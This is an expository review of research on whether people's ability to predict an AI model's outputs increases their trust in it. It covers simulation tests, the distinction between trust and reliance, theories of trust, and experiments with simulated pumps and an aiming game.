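# Do people trust an AI model more when they can predict its outputs?

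## What it means to predict a model, to have it explained and to trust it

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a rule that developers fit to data. For example, a model might estimate an apartment's price from its size and location, or answer a question written in English. The rule is often too large for anyone to read, so researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, look for ways to make it understandable to the people who use the model. They often hope this will lead people to trust the model. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, describe the assumption that people trust AI more when it is more transparent, and note that experiments testing it have had conflicting results.

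One version of the assumption is that people will trust a model more if they can anticipate what it will do with an input they have not seen before. Researchers have used "predicting a model" to refer to at least three different abilities, and "trust" to refer to both an attitude and a behaviour.

### What a person can predict

Predictability is how accurately a person can say in advance what a system will output on new inputs. A person may also try to predict only whether the output will be correct. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested the two separately, using a model that answered questions about photographs by picking from 1,000 possible answers. Some participants guessed the model's exact answer, and others guessed only whether it would answer correctly. People with no experience of the model were right 21.27%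 of the time on the first task and 62.66% on the second. The second figure is about four percentage points above the 58.29% that a person would have scored by always saying "correct".

Being able to predict the model's answer does not guarantee being able to predict whether it will be right, or vice versa. The model often answered "no" to the question "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. Anyone who has noticed this can predict many of its answers without looking at the photograph, but has to look for rain to know whether the answer will be right. Conversely, a person who knows that the model counts badly may expect a wrong answer when it is asked to count a crowd, without knowing which wrong number it will give.

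A user deciding when to follow a system mostly needs the second kind of prediction. She needs to know the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a research programme of this kind, which aims to forecast indicators such as performance or safety for each case, if possible before the system runs. Such a forecast need not reproduce the output or model the mechanism behind it.

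People can also predict how an output changes when the input changes. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have reversed the decision. Predicting a change may take less work than predicting an output from scratch. In the user study from *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants spent much less time on "what if" questions than on working out a model's output in full, which suggests that they did not run through the whole model again.

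A system's reliability, meaning how often it is right or succeeds at its task, is different from all of these abilities. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is predictable but always wrong. Conversely, an amateur can be nearly certain that a strong chess program will beat him and still fail to predict most of its moves.

### How a simulation test works

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests of whether people can predict a model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change to produce a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, revised the second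 test so that the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits.

Hase and Bansal ran both tests with trained undergraduates. One model sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

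1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations of the model's outputs.
4. They predicted the model's outputs on the same new inputs again.

The score is the share of test inputs for which the person correctly guesses the model's output. The effect of the explanations is the score at step 4 minus the score at step 2. The counterfactual test had two rounds. In both, participants saw an input, its correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

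During the prediction phase, the experimenter has to hide the model's output and anything that reveals it. Explanations can easily reveal it. LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model near one input by a short list of weighted features, also displays a predicted probability, so a participant who sees a LIME explanation of the test item can read the answer off it. A high score then doesn't show that the participant can predict the model. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides a test into an initial phase, a learning phase and an evaluation phase, and withholds both outputs and explanations in the last one. In counterfactual simulation, the person does see the original output and its explanation, but the output for the altered input must stay hidden.

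Knowing the correct answers can also inflate a person's score at predicting a model. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the model but can do the task perfectly will match its output 90% of the time by giving the correct answer. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by choosing test items so that the model was right on half of them, which reduces that strategy's score to 50%.

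A similar problem arises in tests on language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helped in predicting its answer to another question about the same passage. Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points, but it also raised that share by 18.2 points on average when the task was to predict other models' answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and had little to do with Llama in particular. The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini, so the figures measure how much useful information the explanations contained, not what people can do with it.

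Scores from different studies may also measure different things. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had people judge whether a model's explanation implied any answer to the changed question, and excluded the question if it implied none. The paper's precision score is the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual output. Hase and Bansal made participants guess every time, because excluding the hard cases favours explanations that cover very little.

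A simpler method would be to ask people whether they understand the model. That measures perceived predictability, which is how predictable a person believes the system to be, and the belief may be wrong. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies and found that they made little distinction between the understanding participants reported and the understanding they demonstrated in a task or quiz. The two could differ greatly. Hase and Bansal had participants rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. But their sample was small, and a modest relationship remains possible. For film reviews, the estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to 5 ranged from 2.9 points lower accuracy to 5.2 points higher.

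### Predicting without an explanation, and the reverse

An explanation is information about why or how a model produced an output. A person may be able to predict a system without understanding it, and may still be unable to predict it after seeing how it works.

After a few months with a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, its owner knows that it will offer "you" after "thank" and her street's name after the house number. She predicts these suggestions from habit, and may have no idea whether the phone counts word pairs, runs a neural network or sends her typing to a distant server. Her mental model, or working picture of the system, covers how it behaves but not the mechanism behind it. Such a model can work well for years and then fail without warning on an unfamiliar input, because she has no way to tell where the pattern stops.

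A program that calculates income tax can be fully explained and still be hard for people to predict. The law behind it is public, and anyone with enough patience could check each step, but hardly anyone could look at a complicated household's papers and say how much tax the program will calculate.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made the same point about AI models. In his strict sense, a person can simulate a model only if they can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an output) may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though the rules are in plain view. Lipton concedes that what counts as a reasonable time is a matter of judgement, but larger models do take longer to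 simulate. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, participants took longer to work out an output as the number of operations rose, and the study concluded that people short of time could not simulate the neural networks at all.

Transparency, meaning showing users a model's internals, may therefore help or hinder prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes apartment-price experiments in which people found the model hardest to predict when it displayed all eight of its coefficients.

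### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), the most common definition of trust in AI research comes from John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they usually ask about it in a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as following its output, overriding it or leaving it in control, and researchers can observe it directly.

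Lee and See's definition of trust involves uncertainty, which complicates the idea that predictability builds trust. A person who could foresee every output of a system and knew which ones were wrong would have little uncertainty left, and so little need to trust it in their sense. Better prediction could make her trust the system more or make trust less necessary.

Many studies have confused the attitude of trust with the behaviour of following a model's advice. Scharowski and colleagues give two examples from 2019. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which they followed the machine. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm handled university admissions, and measured trust with a survey scale. Lai and Tan reported that their explanations increased trust, while Cheng and colleagues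 found no effect. These results do not contradict each other, because the first study measured behaviour and the second measured attitude.

People can rely on a system they do not trust. A lost driver may follow her phone's directions even if it misled her last week, because she has nothing better. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats such "reliance without trust" as a reason to distinguish the two concepts. Differences in trust also don't always lead to differences in reliance. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because an object cannot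 knowingly betray anyone. Even if they are right, the questionnaires still measure some kind of attitude.

### More reliance is not better reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. It also cites evidence that ratings of trust do not show whether people's reliance is appropriate. More trust, like more reliance, is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Trust is warranted when it rests on the system's actual trustworthiness.

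A count of how often people follow an AI does not show whether they follow it when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of all trials, and in about two thirds of those cases they rejected correct advice. Between two of the study's conditions, the rate at which participants followed correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the study concludes that they had not become better at telling good advice from bad.

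A single total for appropriate reliance would have hidden this. Weighted by how often the AI was right, those rates give about 62% appropriate decisions in the first condition and 67% in the second. The total would suggest an improvement, even though a person who accepted every piece of advice without evaluating it would have reached 75%. Studies need to report both rates, one for the cases where the AI is right and one for the cases where it is wrong.

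### Three measures on one apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used three numerical measures across their experiments, which a made-up example can illustrate. A woman looks at the details of an apartment and estimates that it sold for $800,000 (u_1). She then guesses that the model will predict $850,000 (u_m). The model predicts $1,000,000 (m). After seeing this prediction, she gives a final estimate of $900,000 (u_a or u_2 in the formulas below).

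- **Simulation error** is |m - u_m|, the distance between the model's output and her guess at that output. Here it is $150,000. A smaller number means that she predicts the model better.
- **Deviation** is |m - u_a|, the distance between the model's output and her own final estimate. Here it is $100,000. A smaller number means that she ends up closer to the model.
- **Weight of advice** is |u_2 - u_1| / |m - u_1|, the distance she moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the model's output. Here it is $100,000 / $200,000, or 0.5. She went halfway. A value of 0 means that she did not move, and 1 that she adopted the model's figure.

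Simulation error concerns prediction, and the other two concern reliance. None of them measures trust as an attitude.

Deviation alone can mislead. A second person who estimated $900,000 at the start and ignored the model would also have a deviation of $100,000, but his weight of advice would be 0. Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's output, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left those cases out of the average. Because it uses absolute values, it also doesn't distinguish moving toward the model's output from moving away from it, so a person who went from $800,000 down to $700,000 would score 0.5 as well. For yes-or-no decisions, where there is no distance to measure, researchers can use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their first answer for the AI's.

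The order of the questions also matters. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants for a first estimate of each apartment's price after they had already seen the model's predictions for earlier apartments. People with the simplest transparent version gave first estimates closer to the model's outputs before seeing them, probably because they had learned its price per bathroom and per square foot. This easily predicted model had already shifted the baseline against which the experimenters meant to measure its influence. In the final design, they collected all first estimates before mentioning the model.

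To judge whether the woman's reliance was appropriate, we also need to know the apartment's actual sale price. If it sold for $1,000,000, the model's advice cut her error from $200,000 to $100,000. If it sold for $700,000, the same advice doubled her error from $100,000 to $200,000. Her simulation error, deviation and weight of advice are the same in both cases.

### Two ways to vary predictability

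To test whether predictability affects trust, an experimenter can change how the system behaves, for example by programming one robot to respond the same way every time and another to respond erratically, and compare how people feel about the two. Or she can keep the system's behaviour the same and change only what people know about it, by showing them its coefficients, explaining its outputs or letting them practise. The apartment-price experiments took the second approach, since everyone saw the same outputs and only the presentation of the model differed.

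Results from one design do not necessarily apply to the other. A system that behaves more regularly may also fail less often, and people may then trust it for its reliability, whether or not they can predict it. If the system is unchanged, its reliability stays the same and cannot explain a change in trust. But information about a model can impress or overload people without improving their predictions, so the experimenter still has to test whether they predict it better before attributing any change in trust to prediction.

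## Theories of how predictability leads to trust

The results an experimenter should expect from varying predictability depend on why predictability would affect trust. The main theories began as accounts of trust between people, and researchers later adapted them to machines.

### From predictability to faith

*Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) divides trust between romantic partners into predictability, dependability and faith, and proposes that the three develop in that order.

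Predictability concerns particular acts. A woman notices that her new boyfriend has always called when he said he would, so she expects him to call tonight. Dependability concerns his character. She decides that he keeps his word, so she also expects him to repay a loan, although he has never borrowed from her before. Faith concerns how he will treat her in future situations unlike any she has seen, such as a long illness. His predictable behaviour leads to trust because she generalises from it, at each step forming a belief that covers more situations than she has observed.

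The paper also introduced a questionnaire, the Trust Scale. The version on PsyToolkit, a site that hosts psychological questionnaires, includes the item "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner", which measures perceived predictability. According to York University's scoring notes, the total trust score is the sum of the three subscales. If people with predictable partners have higher total scores, this is therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated.

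The survey behind the theory supported the claim that the three components are distinct. But the couples were already established, so the survey could not show that their trust had grown in that order. Forty years later, Rempel's *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* calls the study "seriously under-powered" and notes that there is still little research on how trust develops. Some of his later results suggest that regular behaviour is not enough. Over two years, changes in trust depended less on what happened in a conflict than on whether people credited their partner with good motives. In a retrospective study of couples rebuilding trust after a betrayal, acts that showed commitment predicted success better than extreme consistency did.

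In 1987, Bonnie Muir applied the sequence to machines. An operator would first learn to predict how an automatic controller responds, then come to regard it as dependable, and finally have faith in it under conditions the operator had never encountered. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes Muir's fuller 1994 model as a grid with predictability, dependability and faith as its columns. The rows are three expectations people have of others, taken from the sociologist Bernard Barber: that they will carry on as before, that they are competent, and that they will put one's interests first.

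An experimenter could test Muir's theory by repeatedly asking operators how predictable and dependable a machine is, how much faith they have in it, and how much they trust it overall. If the theory is right, overall trust should track the predictability ratings most closely at first and the faith ratings after long experience. A machine that behaves erratically from the start should have trouble earning any trust.

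### Performance, process and purpose

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) also described three bases for trust, but without the fixed order. In their theory, trust can rest on a system's performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

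A person may know about any one of these without the others. Someone who reads the manual before switching a machine on knows its purpose but hasn't seen it perform, so her trust can begin with something like faith. Lee and See use this to explain why Muir's later experiments with Neville Moray found the reverse of the sequence she had predicted. They also point out that faith in a person depends heavily on motives, and a machine has none of its own. The nearest equivalent is its designers' intentions.

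Lee and See list predictability as one of several characteristics under performance, one of their three bases of trust. But when they sort the terms that earlier researchers used, they put the "predictability" of a 1967 study under process, another of the three.

People also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator who watches a controller for a week infers how it works, and from that, what it is for. If its later behavior contradicts these inferences, she trusts it less. Lee and See add that trust is partly an emotional response to events that confirm or violate expectations, including expectations a person has never put into words. If so, a user might trust a system less after a surprising output, even if the output is correct. An experimenter could test this by comparing users' trust after expected and unexpected outputs that are all correct.

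In this theory, operators tend to trust a system that reliably achieves their goals, or one whose algorithms they can understand and that seems capable of achieving those goals. Regular behaviour alone is not enough for trust, because a system that fails in the same way every time meets neither condition.

Lee and See are mainly concerned with whether trust matches what a system can do, which they call calibration. They use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones. Suppose people rate their trust, from 1 to 7, in one system that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. Before they know how the systems behave, they rate the better one 4.8 and the worse one 4.6. Afterwards, they rate them 6.0 and 2.6. Average trust has fallen from 4.7 to 4.3, but the gap between the ratings has grown from 0.2 to 3.4. An experimenter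 who looked only at the average would conclude that learning about the systems had damaged trust.

### Trusting a model to do something in particular

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2021) starts from a common definition of trust between people, in which one person trusts another if she expects him to act in her interests and is willing to be vulnerable to his actions. It then works out what this requires when someone trusts an AI model.

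Trust requires risk. The user must think that using the model might, but will not certainly, lead to something she does not want. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model takes this kind of risk, because a wrong score may lead her to lend to someone who defaults. If she already knew the right decision, or did not care about the loss, using the model would not involve trust.

This condition rules out experiments in which participants can easily do the task themselves and lose nothing when the model is wrong. Asking those participants whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. For example, Jacovi and colleagues examined ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations of language-processing models. They looked for tasks that take a person more than a few minutes of reading and in which a wrong answer could do some harm. Only two or three qualified,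 including one in which the reader must work out from a scientific article whether a treatment had an effect.

Trust also depends on what the model is being trusted to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. Contracts include giving correct answers, keeping data private and not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it, and a person trusts the model for that contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. She may trust a model to diagnose her rash but not trust it with her medical records, so the question "How much do you trust this system?" needs to specify a contract. Simulation tests have a similar limit, since someone who can predict every diagnosis may still not know whether the model leaks data.

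They call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, this can be tested by making the model better or worse at keeping the contract and seeing whether the trust changes. Their example of unwarranted trust is a person who trusts whichever model has the more polished interface. She will often choose well, because projects with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But if someone made the model worse without telling her or changing the interface, she would go on trusting it. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model performs well.

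An experimenter can estimate how much of people's trust in a model is warranted by measuring their trust, changing how well the model works, and measuring their trust again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of it was warranted. If accuracy fell from 95% to 55% but average trust fell only from 6.0 to 5.7, very little of the trust was warranted, provided that participants had enough time to notice the drop in accuracy.

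Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two routes to warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from a track record, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model decides and finding that it decides as the user thinks it should. If an explanation shows her that a model judges essays partly by counting commas, she can predict it better but should trust it less. If she doesn't know how the task should be done, she gains no intrinsic trust, even from a small decision tree that she can follow perfectly. On this account, making a model easier to simulate should increase trust only among people who know enough to judge its reasoning and who approve of it.

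### Prediction as the goal of trust

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people trust in order to anticipate what will happen under risk, but that the ability to anticipate is a goal of trust and "not necessarily a symptom" of it. A person who wrongly believes that a model will keep its contract trusts the model but cannot predict it. An expert who inspects a model before other people use it may predict it very well without trusting it, because she has nothing at stake. A simulation test can therefore show whether trust has achieved its goal only if the experimenter already has grounds to think that the trust exists.

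Trusting a system may make people feel that they know what it will do. If so, people who trust it will call it predictable in surveys whether or not they can predict it. A correlation between trust and perceived predictability would then be as much evidence that trust affects perception as that perception affects trust. Experimenters can separate these effects by changing how predictable the system is and measuring whether trust changes.

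### A model that is right half the time

Even a very poor model can become useful when people can better predict how it will behave. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that makes a two-way choice and is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation reveals which kinds of case it handles well.

Suppose the model predicts whether loan applicants will repay. There are 200 applicants, of whom 100 have salaries and 100 are self-employed. The model is right about 90 of the salaried applicants and 10 of the self-employed, which makes 100 out of 200. A loan officer who follows it every time is right 100 times. A colleague who knows the pattern follows it for salaried applicants and does the opposite of what it recommends for the self-employed. The share of cases she gets right is

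0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.90

or 180 out of 200, although the model has not changed. She follows 90 of its 100 correct outputs and overrides 90 of its 100 wrong ones. The officer who always follows it accepts all 100 correct outputs and overrides none of the wrong ones.

Reversing the model's output works only because there are two possible answers. If the model estimated apartment prices instead, the colleague would know when to ignore an estimate, but not what the apartment was worth. Her advantage comes from knowing the model's error boundary, meaning which cases it gets wrong.

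It is harder to say whether the officer now trusts the model more. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can see what distinguishes the correct cases from the incorrect ones, not on the model's general performance. On this view, she may have more trust in its correctness on specific cases. This seems right for the salaried applicants. For the self-employed, she is counting on the model to be wrong, and few people would call that trust. If asked to rate her trust from 1 to 7, she might answer 7 for the salaried applicants and 1 for the self-employed. The average is 4, which an officer who knew nothing about the pattern might also give.

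### Trust where prediction runs out

Some sociologists would say that people need less trust once they are well informed. Georg Simmel, writing around 1900, placed trust between knowledge and ignorance. *Trust in the face of uncertainty* explains that, in his view, people who trust know enough to act but not enough to be certain that their trust is justified.

Guido Möllering built on this in *The Nature of Trust* (2001) by arguing that people's grounds for trusting explain much less of their trust than researchers commonly assume. The rest requires a kind of faith, which he calls suspension. In *Why do we trust?* (2006), he describes people who set uncertainty aside while knowing that they may have to reconsider it if the facts contradict them. *The Leap of Faith* applies the idea to temporary project teams, whose members have to trust strangers at once. They have good reasons to expect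 professional behaviour from each other but could still be exploited.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence, in which a person does not consider the alternatives. *Trust in Online Technology* makes a similar distinction. A confident person has such strong evidence of a good outcome that she pays little attention to bad ones, while a trusting person recognises that she may be disappointed and accepts the risk. Diego Gambetta defined trust as a person's estimate, before she can check, of the probability that someone will act in a way that helps her. He too thought trust matters only when the other party is able to let her down.

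Applied to AI, the argument implies that people who could predict a model completely would rely on their predictions instead of trust. A radiologist who knew exactly which scans a model would misread could use it for all the others much as she uses a thermometer. This is hard to detect with a questionnaire, because people may say they trust a system when they are simply sure what it will do. Behaviour might be better evidence. People who report more trust in a system should rely on it more while they cannot predict it, but this relationship should weaken once they can, because they would then act on their predictions. This is compatible with Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding is impractical and matters less in stable, well-structured settings.

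The disagreement with the psychologists is partly about words. Rempel describes high trust as a state with almost no doubt in it, while Möllering says that trust requires uncertainty. But Rempel is describing how certain a person feels, and Möllering is describing how much evidence she has. The woman who has faith in her boyfriend feels sure that he would look after her in a long illness, though nothing she has seen could prove it. More evidence can increase her trust as long as some uncertainty remains. Experiments on AI usually leave people with a lot of uncertainty. For example, newcomers to the photograph model guessed its exact answer about a fifth of the time.

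### Foreseeing failure

A simpler objection is that a person who can foresee a system's failures should trust it less. For example, a translation program that drops every "not" is easy to predict, but a translator who knows about this flaw should not use it for court documents.

Rempel now uses "distrust" for a confident expectation of a bad outcome and "low trust" for having no idea what to expect. Under these definitions, better prediction should move people out of low trust, but whether they then trust or distrust a model depends on what they expect it to do. Jacovi and colleagues consider distrust desirable when it is warranted, because it lets people keep using an imperfect model while avoiding it where it fails.

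Learning to predict a model's mistakes can also lower people's trust in a good model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Once users learn to recognise its mistakes, those who had assumed it was right 99% of the time have reason to trust it less overall, and those who had assumed 70% have reason to trust it more. The effect of better prediction therefore depends on what people believed beforehand, and the same experiment could give opposite results with enthusiasts and sceptics.

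### Rival predictions

These theories imply different results for the following experiment. Suppose two models make yes-or-no decisions, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. The experimenter teaches half of the participants to predict their model's outputs, including which will be wrong, and then compares their trust with that of untrained participants, who have a moderate opinion of both models.

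| Trust rises with predictability | Overall trust in the 90% model | Overall trust in the 60% model | Trust in single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Rises | Rises | Rises for correct and wrong outputs alike |
| Only for competent systems | Rises | Stays level or falls | Moves with overall trust in that model |
| Only case by case | May not change | May not change | Rises for correct outputs, falls for wrong ones |

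The claim that trust always rises is a simple version of the first stage of the older sequence, in which regular behaviour builds trust whatever the behaviour is. Neither Rempel, Holmes and Zanna nor Muir went that far, because their later stages depend on what people conclude about a partner or a machine. Lee and See's theory fits the claim about competent systems, because they expect operators to trust systems that achieve the operators' goals. They also describe trust as specific when it follows a particular function or moment. This allows trust to vary from case to case, as Jacovi and colleagues illustrate with a model that has 50% accuracy.

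An experimenter who tests only the 90% model and asks a single question about overall trust cannot tell which of these claims is true. If trust rose, predictability could be raising trust in all systems or only in competent ones. If average trust stayed the same, participants might still have learned to trust the correct outputs much more and the wrong ones much less.

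## Experiments that change how regular a system's behaviour is

Experimenters can test whether regularity raises trust by programming one pump to deliver 10% too much every time, which an operator can learn to expect, and another to miss by an unpredictable amount each time. If people trust the first pump more although both make equally large errors, regularity has raised their trust. Researchers have run experiments like this since the 1980s, mostly with simulated machinery and small groups of students. Participants often trusted the more regular system more, but it was usually also easier to work with.

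### Faults in a simulated dairy

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The operators controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. The faults lowered trust for several trials. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt a simulation of this kind, notes that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued.

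The pump was still faulty during that recovery. The operators may have learned to predict its behaviour and allow for it, which would fit the idea that predictability builds trust. But they may also have got production back up, or just lowered their expectations. Trust ratings alone cannot show which happened.

Muir and Moray varied the type of error in experiments in the 1980s, later published as *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). A pump could follow the operator's command exactly, miss by a constant amount or miss by a varying amount, and the display of its flow rate could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust was highest without errors, lower with constant errors and lowest with variable ones, whether the fault was in the pump or the display. Trust also grew from run to run when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when its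 error varied.

These results suggest that people trust a regular fault more than an irregular one, but they come from six male engineering students. Muir had expected trust in a machine to begin with predictability, yet *Trust in automation. Part II* emphasises that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a pump also spread to another function of the same pump, but not to independent equipment.

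Perceived competence could explain why variable errors reduced trust more. Operators may see a pump that delivers a different amount each time as broken, but one that always delivers slightly too much as only badly adjusted. They might trust the inconsistent pump less because they think it is worse, rather than because they find it harder to predict.

### Constant and variable errors of different sizes

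Jieun Lee repeated the experiment twice with Japanese students. The students had to send as much milk as possible to the output tank at between 70 and 85 degrees. The system discarded hotter milk and recirculated cooler milk. The constant error made the pump's flow 10% higher than requested. The variable error was random, with a standard deviation of 2% of the requested flow. Each student worked with all nine combinations of pump and display, and rated the pump on scales from 0 to 100.

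Errors in the display produced the same order as in the original experiment. The table shows average ratings calculated from the results for the nine combinations.

| Display of the pump's flow | Overall trust, first replication | Overall trust, second replication | Trust in the display, first replication | Trust in the display, second replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.0 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 74.8 |
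| Always 10% too high | 79.0 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 73.3 |
| Wrong by a varying amount | 74.9 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 59.6 |

In the second replication, a constant error lowered trust in the display by 1.5 points and a variable error lowered it by 15. The only statistically significant difference in overall trust in either replication was between accurate and variable displays. The analyses excluded people who let the milk run out and crashed the plant, which left nine people in the first replication and ten in the second.

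An operator might also not notice a constant error in a display, because a reading that is always 10% too high looks steady, whereas one that fluctuates looks wrong. Nine of the twelve students in the first replication said they knew there were errors, but they could not tell pump errors from display errors. If people trusted the constant display more because they had not noticed its error, predictability did not cause the extra trust.

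Trust followed a different order when the errors were in the pump itself. Average trust in the first replication was 80.3 with an exact pump, 76.3 with a constant error and 80.3 with a variable error, and the second replication gave almost the same figures. The differences were not significant, and they do not suggest that people trust regular errors more. The sizes of the errors probably explain this order. The variable error had a standard deviation of 2%, which makes the average miss about 1.6%, and the constant error was roughly six times as large. The constant error also harmed production more. In the first replication, students successfully pasteurised 90.8% of the milk with the constant error and 95.1% with the variable one.

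Jieun Lee also had the students rate the pump's predictability (how well they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment) and its dependability (how far they could count on it to do its job). At four points in the first replication, the dependability ratings accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in overall trust, and the predictability ratings for 42% to 83%. In the second replication, predictability never accounted for more than 46%, and faith in how the pump would cope in future was the best predictor of overall trust at the end of training.

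Predictability may still matter considerably. Asking people whether they can count on a pump is almost the same as asking whether they trust it, so the two answers should agree closely. The ratings also overlapped so much at some points that the analysis could not reliably separate their effects. The replications cast doubt on a fixed order. Muir and Moray had reported that faith was the best predictor of trust, but *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) did not find this. In the two experiments of *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later.

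Jieun Lee also compared two types of failure in a driving simulator. A system limitation is one a driver can know about in advance, such as trouble detecting lane markings in bad weather. A malfunction is a hardware or software fault that the driver cannot foresee. Lee expected trust to recover after a limitation but not after a malfunction, but she concluded that drivers cared more about whether a failure put them in serious danger than about which type it was. How much people care about predictability may therefore depend on how much harm a failure could do them.

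### A partner that always misses to the same side

Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, tried more carefully to keep accuracy constant. Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, played a game in which missiles fell towards cities at the bottom of the screen. A software agent moved the crosshair towards the missiles. Players could take over the aiming whenever they liked, and only they could fire.

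Four of the agents were imperfect. Two of them always aimed to one side of the target, for example above it and to the right. The program picked the direction at random for each player and kept it fixed. These agents also had some random error, so they were not perfectly regular. The other two had only random error. In each pair, the reliable agent would hit about 70% of the missiles without a player's help, and the other would hit about 30%. Players also had a session with no agent and one with an agent that aimed perfectly.

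Each session had three 90-second rounds. Missiles appeared every four seconds in the first round, every two seconds in the second and once a second in the third. After each round, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. After each session, they completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is. Daronnat and colleagues measured reliance by how long players controlled the crosshair themselves, counting less time as more reliance.

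| Agent | Trust | Seconds in control per round | Workload | Share of missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, regular errors (Alpha) | 7.82 | 5.34 | 9.64 | 0.82 |
| Reliable, random errors (Gamma) | 6.28 | 10.61 | 11.57 | 0.72 |
| Unreliable, regular errors (Beta) | 2.16 | 24.18 | 14.62 | 0.60 |
| Unreliable, random errors (Delta) | 2.17 | 27.68 | 15.47 | 0.58 |
| Perfect (Epsilon) | 10.61 | 1.02 | 4.79 | 0.98 |
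| None | – | 25.12 | – | 0.64 |

The paper's method section names Alpha and Gamma as the reliable agents in one passage, but Beta and Delta in a later one. Only the first version fits the results, since players did much better with Alpha and Gamma.

Among the reliable agents, players trusted the one with regular errors 1.54 points more and spent half as long correcting it. Both differences were statistically significant, and the difference in trust was large relative to the spread of the ratings. Among the unreliable agents, regularity made no difference to trust but made the work slightly less demanding, so predictable behaviour in a system can apparently help people without increasing their trust in it.

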